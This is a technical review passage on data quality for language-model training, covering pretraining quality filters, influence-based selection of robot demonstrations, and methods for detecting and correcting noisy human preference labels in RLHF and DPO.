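Human preferences did influence the best fastText filter indirectly, through Reddit users' votes. Its examples of good text were a set of instructions with answers and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the CORE score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 41.0% to 35.7%, even though most people would probably call an encyclopedia the better source.

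### What a quality classifier selects

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) explains how a source can look excellent but be a poor guide. It studies filters like the fastText one, which learn to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text and keep the pages that most resemble the collection.

The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, generally rose as the selection became stricter. But for most of the high-quality collections, the models got better at predicting the collection only up to a point, and then got worse. For two collections, the strictest selections produced models that predicted the collection less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. This suggests that stricter selection did not keep making the selected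 text more like the high-quality collection.

The reason lies in what the classifier measures. Let $h$ be a document's probability under the high-quality collection and $w$ its probability under ordinary web text. A classifier that separates the two sources as well as possible gives the document a score of

$$\frac{h}{h + w}.$$

A document scores highly if it is much more common in the collection than on the web, even if it is rare in both.

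Suppose news articles make up 10% of the collection and 5% of the web, while worked science problems make up 2% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. The news articles score 0.67 and the science problems 0.95. A strict filter keeps the science problems and drops the news, although news is five times as common in the collection. A model trained on the result will be good at science questions but bad at predicting most of the collection.

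To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one collection into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept improving on the highest-scoring part and got much worse on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a larger model on that part improved its ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on the full collection did not.

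Filtered web text can be better training data than the collection that guided the filter. In one experiment, a model trained on a large reference set scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy, while a model trained on the top 1% of web text, chosen by a classifier that used the same reference set, scored 53.8%. But the reference set was the top 20% of web text from an earlier round of filtering, so the experiment compares a strict filter with a loose one and is weaker evidence about collections that people assembled by hand.

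Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a ranking reflects quality in general. If one dataset is truly cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean data should predict even the dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. This pattern mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in more of the documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score. The scores seem to measure how closely a text matches the usual tests in subject and style, so a ranking that works for one purpose may be wrong for another.

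### When unfiltered data wins

Filtering also removes information that a larger model may be able to use, even if a smaller one can't. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* which dataset gives the best model when computing power is unlimited.

They drew a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DataComp-LM procedure, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other datasets.

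Unfiltered data went from the worst choice to the best as the computing budget grew. Models with 15 million parameters trained on it showed no sign of ever overtaking those trained on four of the five filtered versions, but at 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered data beat those trained on all five after enough training.

For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered data overtook one of the filtered versions after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, and ten times the size projected for 2030 in one forecast. The estimate extrapolates to 24,000 times as much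 data as the 10-billion-token sample. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is scarce.

The choice of measure may also have favoured the unfiltered data. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predicted text, but Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter can improve test scores without improving the prediction of high-quality text. In addition, the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the small sample, so large models had very little to learn from.

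Mohri and colleagues got more surprising results when they added artificial junk to the original sample. In separate runs, they added documents made of random strings of letters and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both made small models worse. For the model with 330 million parameters, the random strings did little harm, and the shuffled pages improved performance except when they outnumbered the original pages by eight to one. Even then, the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that they are connected.

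Their mathematical model suggests why size matters. A simple linear model has to learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap, some of them useful and others junk. If the tasks involve $\rho$ separate patterns and the model has room for $r$ of them, its lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 \; + \; \text{unavoidable noise},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the $j$-th strongest pattern. A small model keeps the strongest patterns and loses the rest, so strong junk can crowd out something useful. Once $r$ reaches $\rho$, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing.

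On this evidence, people who remove ugly pages from a pretraining corpus may be doing work that only smaller training runs need.

### Judging an answer is a different task

Using people to correct demonstrations relies on a different skill from asking them which data is useful for training. An annotator can check a solution to a school mathematics problem without knowing what else is in the dataset or how training works. Judging whether a web page is useful for pretraining requires predicting the effects of training, which even the researchers who run it do poorly.

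Wrong answers also affect training in a way that junk does not. In the linear model, junk is harmless because its inputs look different, so a large model can handle it separately. But a wrong answer to an ordinary question has the same input as a right one. If a fifth of the demonstrations give Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model of any size has no way to determine from the question which demonstrations to imitate.

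Mohri and colleagues use the same example and also expect false statements of this kind to do harm, but they did not train a model on them. They argue instead that such statements are rare on the web. In four school and university subjects, they had a language model check web pages against the answers to test questions. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Demonstrations written by people who don't know the subject well enough could easily contain a much larger share of errors.

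The simulations with ILR support the claim that correct answers matter. Perfect comparisons made the demonstrations more accurate, and the models trained on them improved.

However, one recent study found almost no relationship between the accuracy of synthetic examples' labels and how well classifiers trained on them performed. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compared five ways of choosing synthetic examples for classifying news and sentiment in four African languages. A language model judged whether each example had the right label. The method with the most accurate labels, at 90.4%, produced classifiers with an average F1 score of 0.163. Taking the first examples generated gave only 76.7% correct labels but a score of 0.167. Across the eight combinations of task and language, the average rank correlation between label accuracy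 and the final score was 0.04.

This is only weak evidence that correctness doesn't matter. Each selection contained just 64 synthetic examples, with one random seed and no human check of the labels. The classifiers barely worked, and most methods got the same score in three of the eight settings. Without those settings, the correlation rose to 0.50, but the method with the most accurate labels still didn't produce the best classifiers. Ha Xuan and colleagues present the work as a case study and recommend reporting both label quality and model performance for the same selected data, which would be sensible for human rankings too.

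Some of the other findings do apply to demonstrations. An example's value still depends on the rest of the set, so a developer who keeps only the highest-ranked demonstrations can end up with a narrow collection, as happened with web text. ILR partly avoids this because it keeps every prompt and changes only the answers, so the dataset still covers the same subjects, although the answers can become more alike.

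The tolerance for low-quality data in pretraining probably does not extend to fine-tuning on demonstrations. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and a prompt can later draw on the useful part of it. Demonstrations set the model's usual behaviour, so a model trained on careless answers will tend to write them. Mohri and colleagues tested only pretraining and leave open how the later stages would change their results.

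### Selecting demonstrations by their effect

Robot datasets often contain only successful demonstrations, so people have to rank them by smoothness, speed or apparent skill rather than by correctness. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) compared this kind of quality with each demonstration's estimated effect on the trained robot.

Removing every demonstration in turn and retraining would measure the effect directly, but at enormous cost. CUPID uses influence functions, which estimate the result from a single trained policy:

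$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\xi).$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected result, with 1 for success and −1 for failure, and $\ell(\xi)$ is its imitation loss on demonstration $\xi$. The last gradient shows how extra weight on the demonstration would pull on the policy's parameters. $H$, the curvature of the total loss, converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and $\nabla J$ converts the parameter change into a change in $J$.

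In practice the method works as follows.

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it 100 times in simulation, or 25 times on a real robot, and record which runs succeed.
3. For each action in those runs, estimate how much each demonstration made the policy more likely to take it.
4. Add up these estimates, counting them as positive in successful runs and negative in failures.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals, or add new ones with the highest.

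Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark with quality labels for its demonstrations. DemInf, a competing method that looks for diverse and predictable demonstrations, made the best selections as judged by the labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well as or better than those trained on DemInf's. A version of CUPID that gave equal weight to influence and an automatic quality score did best, and it beat selection by the labels themselves in three of five settings.

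The benefit of removing poor demonstrations varied greatly between tasks. On a difficult two-armed task, some demonstrations made the policy worse. On another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, even though some of them ranked low in the labels. On the easiest task, about 15% of the data was enough. A developer can't tell from a quality ranking alone which of these situations applies.

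Quality scores could also mislead. In one test on a real robot, two-thirds of the demonstrations pushed a bin under a shelf and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made pushing unreliable. The original policy always pushed and always failed. CUPID traced the failures to the pushing demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84–88% of the time. The pushing demonstrations got higher quality scores because they varied less, so policies trained on data selected by those scores kept pushing.

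The test was somewhat unfair to the quality scores, since CUPID could use runs made after the weight had changed. A person ranking the original videos would also have lacked this information. Someone who had watched the robot fail might well have preferred the other technique, but the experiment included no such person. RoboMimic's labels are also broad tiers, so Agia and colleagues did not test direct comparisons between demonstrations.

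Influence estimates also have weaknesses. Computing them for a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy, and they are noisy when based on few runs. They also score demonstrations one at a time and add up the scores, so they can miss redundancy among the selected demonstrations, much as an annotator would.

A check that takes less computing is to train small models on whole datasets and compare their scores. In DataComp-LM, the scores of ten data selections on a 412-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller run took 26 hours on one H100 chip, compared with 3,700 for the larger one. A developer could test a human ranking in the same way, by comparing small models trained on the top-ranked data with small models trained on a random sample of equal size.

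Both checks need a reliable way to tell whether the trained model did well. An observer can see whether a robot moved the bin, and a multiple-choice test has an answer key. For open-ended writing, someone has to judge the model's outputs, so a developer still has to collect those judgements before selecting data by its effect on the model.

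## The case for keeping output comparisons and cleaning them

If developers have to collect judgements of a model's outputs anyway, they could train on those judgements. Much of the research on preference data takes this approach. It treats comparing two answers as a sound way to learn what people want, and tries to find and repair the bad comparisons.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) gathered error rates from earlier papers and concluded that 20–40% of the preferences used in training are noisy. Crowd workers judging chatbot answers disagreed with the reference labels 19–37% of the time. AI judges and reward models were not clearly better, with error rates of 15–42% depending on the task.

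Disagreement between two annotators is a different measure, and it overstates how often each of them is wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators make mistakes independently, each with probability $\varepsilon$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2.$$

The 73% agreement rate mentioned earlier for general instructions then implies that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time, not 27%. The real rate is higher if annotators share mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. It is lower if some pairs have no right answer and people just differ in taste. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes noisy and inconsistent feedback as especially common in subjective tasks.

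*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a shared mistake of this kind. The researchers used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that an answer's assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought it contained. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, which would mean that the annotators' systematic error passes into the model.

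### Eight reward models as a second opinion

The most detailed study of wrong labels is *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* by Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024). They counted how many of eight leading reward models agreed with each human label in Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
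|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee therefore disputed about 26% of the labels. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. For example, when one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

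To find out what had gone wrong, three people reread 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices. The earlier breakdown of annotator disagreements comes from this review. Among pairs where no reward model had agreed with the original label and most of the three readers also rejected it, Yeh and colleagues classed 64% as plain mistakes. On that estimate, plain mistakes in the first row make up less than 5% of the dataset. Other rows contain mistakes too, but it would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of the labels are errors.

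Many pairs had no good answer, but the original annotators had to pick one anyway. Among the pairs where the readers judged both answers bad, 39% had harmful advice in both and 36% had false or irrelevant content in both. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) also found toxic answers in HH-RLHF, along with pairs that even people struggle to tell apart, and produced a cleaned version for testing reward models.

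Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their committee of reward models may not match what people prefer. Reward models often learn from the same few datasets, such as UltraFeedback, so eight of them can easily share a bias. The three readers did prefer the originally chosen answer more often as more of the committee agreed with it, which is some reassurance.

### What noise does to a model

Gao and colleagues measured the damage by adding known amounts of noise. They treated the verdicts of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A 770-million-parameter SFT model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They then corrupted the verdicts in one of three ways:

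- flipping a fixed share of the labels at random;
- choosing the better answer with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, so that mistakes are most common when two answers are close;
- adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing them.

They trained the SFT model on the noisy pairs with DPO, then used the uncorrupted reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original SFT model.

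When noise was 30% or lower, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The three kinds of noise were similarly harmful at the same rate.

The earlier calculation about random flips helps explain this curve. If the true gap between two answers is 1, finding the better one takes about 8 times as many comparisons when 30% of labels are flipped as when none are, and over 100 times as many when 45% are. The number of training pairs stayed the same in these experiments, so the useful signal disappeared quickly as the noise approached 50%.

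Shen and colleagues were more optimistic, calling four public datasets "extremely noise invariant". They flipped labels in the datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy.

Reporting results as shares of peak accuracy makes them look better than they are. Yeh and colleagues' DPO model, trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, predicted 72% of the preferences in its test set. If the best reward model in Shen and colleagues' experiment was about as accurate, random guessing would reach 69% of its accuracy. The lowest result, 79% of peak accuracy on HH-RLHF, would then mean getting only 57% of pairs right.

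The labels also contained mistakes before the flips. If 16% were already wrong, randomly flipping 30% of all the labels would leave about 36% wrong.

In both studies, moderate random noise did limited harm, but the studies measured different things. A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, while the policy also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. The table below applies the formula for the ideal policy to a pair with a true gap of 1, assuming that the reward model fits the noisy labels exactly. It uses $\beta = 0.5$, the value Gao and colleagues used in their main experiments.

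| Labels flipped at random | Fitted gap | Better answer scores higher? | Odds of the better answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Yes | 7.4 |
| 20% | 0.57 | Yes | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.37 | Yes | 2.1 |
| 45% | 0.09 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.00 | No difference | 1.0 |

With 45% noise, a reward model can therefore be completely accurate and still almost useless for training. In practice its accuracy also falls, because it cannot fit such small gaps reliably with limited data.

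Gao and colleagues also tried to protect the policy with a stronger KL penalty, but this did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Their noise weakened the preferences without favouring any particular kind of answer, so the stronger penalty probably held back mostly useful changes.

For the same reason, neither study shows what happens when annotators share a bias. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of noise matters more than its type, but this applies only to noise that is random or depends on how close two answers are. A systematic error can reverse the learned order even when only 20% of all labels are wrong, as the earlier example about length showed.

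### Choosing a dataset before cleaning it

Shen and colleagues proposed comparing preference datasets by their size, their tolerance of noise and how much the two answers in each pair differ.

Adding data helped less than might be expected. It usually improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, but larger reward models gained less from it. The gains were largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling added 2.4–4.7% on average. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes made the results worse. SafeRLHF did best on safety at every size tested, and in one comparison 10,000 of its examples beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers report how much training on the full dataset improves results over training on 10–25% of it.

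The noise test can reveal problems already in a dataset. As the researchers flipped more labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF and on comparisons from the LMSYS Arena drifted toward 50% confidence faster than models trained on the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF contained more noise to begin with. Surprisingly, flipping labels also made confidence more accurate. On UltraFeedback, 30% label noise cut the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward model had apparently been overconfident, and the noise lowered its confidence.

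To test the third measure, the researchers selected pairs whose answers clearly differed in content and compared them with a random selection of the same size. These pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. A developer with a large reward model may therefore gain little from searching for such pairs.

### Removing suspicious pairs

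Developers can also use reward models to find the bad labels in a dataset they already have. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four datasets. Most of the methods look for suspicious pairs and then either remove them or flip their labels. Three of them work as follows:

- **Reward difference:** train eight reward models on the dataset itself and average their scores. Treat the pairs with the smallest value of $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ as mislabelled, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose.
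- **Majority vote:** ask six public reward models which answer is better. Treat the label as wrong if more than half of them prefer the rejected answer.
- **Single judge:** ask GPT-4o to score both answers, and treat the label as wrong if the rejected answer gets a higher score.

Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. A separate reward model scored the answers:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
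|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward difference, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward difference, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Single judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs after a majority vote gave the best average score on all four datasets. When tested across five base models, this method beat no cleaning in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including every one on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF.

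The evidence for filtering by reward difference is much weaker. The table shows the best of four settings, which removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. Of the 16 combinations of setting and dataset, only 6 beat no cleaning on average reward. On HH-RLHF, removing 10% or 30% beat no cleaning but removing 20% did not, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Removing suspicious pairs was usually safer than flipping their labels. Five methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping only helps if one answer is good and the annotator picked the other. No label can make a pair useful if its prompt is poor, and Yeh and Li found many poor prompts when they examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Examples included a bare greeting and a request for product descriptions with no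 product data.

Better prompts may account for part of the benefit of cleaning. Another method ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts that covered the most topics and requirements. It did better than no cleaning on three datasets, though the difference on HelpSteer2 was tiny.

Yeh and colleagues' earlier method flipped labels that all eight reward models contradicted, removed harmlessness pairs with little support from those models, and kept other disputed pairs because they might reflect real differences in taste. GPT-4o judged the resulting model at least as good as the original on 77% of 100 prompts. Accuracy on preference prediction was also higher, at 83% against 72%, but each model had its own test set, and a cleaned test set is easier to predict.

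Part of that recipe, which was developed by studying one dataset, did not carry over to others. In the later benchmark, flipping only the labels that every committee member rejected raised the average score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.84, but cut it on SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.20.

Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many mistakes each method found or how many good labels it discarded. The scores also favour methods whose judges have preferences similar to those of the final reward model. A second measure, based on GPT-4o's verdicts, counted ties as successes, so a rate above 50% does not prove an improvement. A human check on 50 prompts agreed well with GPT-4o's verdicts.

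### Why a reward model can't reliably check its own labels

Filtering by reward difference assumes that most labels are right for every kind of pair. A reward model learns from the majority, so it can flag a label that goes against a clear pattern. If most labels for some kind of pair are wrong, the filter removes the correct ones.

The earlier example about length, in which annotators' bias reversed the order in a quarter of the pairs, shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model fits all the labels exactly. Its scores divide the dataset into four groups:

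| Kind of pair | Annotator chose | Share of dataset | Score gap, chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Better answer | 54.8% | +1.00 |
| Unaffected | Worse answer | 20.2% | −1.00 |
| Affected by length bias | Longer, worse answer | 16.0% | +0.57 |
| Affected by length bias | Shorter, better answer | 9.0% | −0.57 |

If the developer now removes the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the filter first removes all 20.2% in the second row, as the developer wanted. It then removes all 9.0% in the last row, the only pairs where annotators had resisted the bias, so every remaining label in the affected quarter favours the longer, worse answer.

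A reward model trained on the filtered data would favour longer answers more strongly, even though the share of labels that favour the better answer rises from 64% to 78%. An audit that checked only the average would miss this problem. Flipping the suspicious labels instead of removing them would make the correct labels in the last row wrong.

Outside reward models can avoid this problem if their mistakes differ from the annotators'. Majority voting depends on that assumption. If the outside models also overrate length, they will remove the same correct labels.

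Filtering out close pairs helps with only some kinds of noise, even with perfect knowledge of which pairs are close. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear score gap, filtering helped against the two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. Keeping pairs with at least 80% confidence worked well, even though it removed over half the data. Filtering did not help against random flips, because they were just as common among the clear pairs. An overly strict threshold also removed too much data.

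### Giving some pairs more weight

Removing a pair is an all-or-nothing decision. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* instead gives each pair a weight. A small model first trains on a sample of human comparisons, then labels the remaining pairs. If it scores the two answers $s_1$ and $s_2$, with $s_1$ the higher, the pair's weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_1 - s_2) - 0.5\big).$$

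A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives a weight of about 0.91. This weight multiplies the larger model's DPO loss on each pair, so pairs that the small model scores similarly have little effect.

The small models had no more than 0.5 billion parameters, so labeling with them is much cheaper than hiring people or calling a large model. Their most confident labels can work better than human ones. In a preliminary test on HH-RLHF, the most confident 30% also worked better than the small models' full set of labels.

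The results come from single runs and rely on a reward model to compare each trained model with an SFT model. Each method's SFT stage also used the answers its own annotator preferred, and this difference makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to the weights.

Weighting assumes that the small model is more often right when it is confident. That is reasonable for close calls, but not when the model has a systematic bias. If the small model learns from the human sample that long answers are better, it will be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length, and those pairs will get the most weight.

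### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Automatic cleaning adds no new human judgements. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, add a small number where they should matter most. Their method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, starts with labels from a language model and repeats these steps:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels.
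2. Sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels.
3. Keep the pairs with strong agreement, which are probably correct.
4. Flip the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly.
5. Ask people to label the next most doubtful pairs.
6. Build a new training set from the reliable pairs and the human labels. Leave out pairs near the doubtful region, and repeat the human labels several times so that the much larger number of machine labels does not drown them out.

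Xu and colleagues got the best trade-off by doing this on a quarter of the data. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human test labels 74.7% of the time. After people labelled a number of pairs equal to 6% of the full dataset, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labelled the equivalent of 7% of the dataset. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy much less.

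The experimenters then trained models with DPO and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare their answers with those of an SFT model.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Models trained with RLTHF scored only 2–3 points higher than models trained on the full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to leaving out noisy pairs.

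Without human labels, five rounds of self-cleaning raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on TL;DR. The reward model could identify doubtful labels, but it had no new information to correct them with. Human labels alone, without the repetition and the removal of pairs near the doubtful region, raised accuracy to only about 76% on both datasets.

The "human" corrections came from the labels already in each dataset, so the study does not test whether people would judge the doubtful pairs well. People may disagree most on those pairs. The 89.6% accuracy is also hard to compare with the 72% that Yeh and colleagues' model achieved on HH-RLHF, and the two studies probably used different test labels.

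RLTHF assumes that the language model's confident labels are mostly right. People check a sample of them containing less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal that the model has misunderstood the task, but a bias that affects only some of the pairs could easily go unnoticed, because outside the sample the method keeps confident labels and sends people only the doubtful ones.

### Asking for reasons as well as choices

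A preference label does not show why the annotator chose an answer. In one HH-RLHF example, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The preferred answer suggested board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. An annotator who had to explain this choice might have noticed the mistake.

Yeh and colleagues used written explanations to separate mistakes from differences in taste. They did not use the explanations to train a model, though a developer could. One way would be to add a second term to the preference loss:

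$$-\lambda \log \pi(e \mid x, y_w, y_l),$$

where $e$ is the written reason and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The model would then learn to predict the reason as well as the choice. If an annotator wrote that an answer was better because its calculation was correct, the model would have less cause to attribute the preference to length.

This assumes that people know why they made their choice. Hosking and colleagues' results make that doubtful, since an assertive tone can make people misjudge an answer's accuracy. Someone influenced by the tone might sincerely write that the answer was more accurate, and training on that reason would reinforce the mistake. Writing explanations also takes time that annotators could spend on more comparisons.

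Yeh and colleagues recommend a simpler change, which is to give annotators a "both are bad" option so that developers can remove those pairs. They also suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when every reward model disagrees with it, and assigning more people to pairs on which the reward models disagree with each other.

### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss to allow for wrong labels. Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that each label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* adds its weights to rDPO and other methods.

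Let $z$ be the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. It is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. The ordinary loss is $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$, and the corrected loss is

$$\hat{\ell}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The second term, $\ell(-z)$, is the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. Subtracting some of it cancels the average effect of flipped labels.

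Take a pair in which answer A is better than B, and suppose the model currently favours A by $z = 1$. If 20% of labels flip, the results are:

| Label | Probability | Ordinary DPO loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 80% | 0.313 | −0.020 |
| B is better | 20% | 1.313 | 1.647 |
| Average | | 0.513 | 0.313 |

The corrected loss averages 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss would be if every label were correct. The two are equal for any value of $z$, so with enough data the model should learn as if no labels had been flipped.

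But most pairs have only one label, and the correction does not identify which of those labels are wrong. It also strengthens each label's effect on training. Ordinary DPO pushes less as the model comes to favour the chosen answer, because the loss flattens out. The corrected loss keeps falling at a rate of at least $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or one third when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the label is wrong, training keeps pushing the model toward the worse answer unless similar pairs with correct labels counteract this. This could encourage overoptimization.

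The correction does even more harm when errors are systematic. In the example about length, the flip rate is 20% overall but 80% in the affected quarter. For a pair in that quarter like the one above, ordinary DPO would have an average loss of 1.113. A correction that assumes a 20% flip rate, which is the right overall average, raises the loss to 1.313, the same as ordinary DPO would have if every label were wrong.

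Yeh and Li's published scores do not favour this correction in practice. Without any cleaning, plain DPO scored higher than rDPO on all four datasets:

| Training method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| rDPO, no cleaning | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, after removal by majority vote | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

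Cleaning the data improved rDPO every time, but rDPO still scored below plain DPO on the original data. A better estimate of the flip rate or different training settings might narrow the gap. On these datasets, removing suspicious pairs worked better than assuming every label was equally likely to be wrong.

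## Where the two approaches part

Cleaning the labels and correcting the loss both keep the basic plan of RLHF, which is to train the model on preferences. ILR uses the same judgements to revise the dataset instead, on the view that they help more there, at least when the demonstrations are also faulty. The two approaches differ on why DPO failed in that case, where better answers come from, how far revision can improve a dataset, and how much a comparison can reveal.

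### Is the problem DPO or output comparison?

DPO's failure could come from its loss, the pairs annotators saw, or preference training itself. Ye and colleagues tested the first two possibilities in their smaller GSM8K setting by changing one part of DPO at a time.

| Method | What changes | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | Loss meant to cope with noisy preferences | 36.0% | 34.6% |
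| cDPO | Loss meant to cope with noisy preferences | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | Loss meant to cope with noisy preferences | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| sDPO | Models trained on separate halves of the data write the answers | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| wsDPO | The annotator compares existing demonstrations with model answers | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| ILR | Comparisons edit the dataset | 36.5% | 37.9% |

The wsDPO result is the most useful because the annotator sees the same kind of pair as in ILR. The two methods perform almost equally after one round, but ILR is 3 points ahead after four. This suggests that ILR's advantage comes from how it uses the comparisons rather than from what the annotator compares. But ILR also restarts from the base model each round, and the experiment does not separate the effect of restarting from that of editing the data.

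Ye and colleagues discarded doubtful comparisons for DPO as well as ILR, so the earlier suspicion that ILR led partly because it alone did this was mistaken. They trained DPO on only its most confident comparisons, the top 15% in the simulations and the top 30% in the study with people. Without this filter, DPO scored 32% instead of 36% after one round in this setting.

None of these variants uses a separate reward model. Methods that do usually train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. The reward model scores new answers throughout training, which gives the policy more feedback than DPO does but also more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

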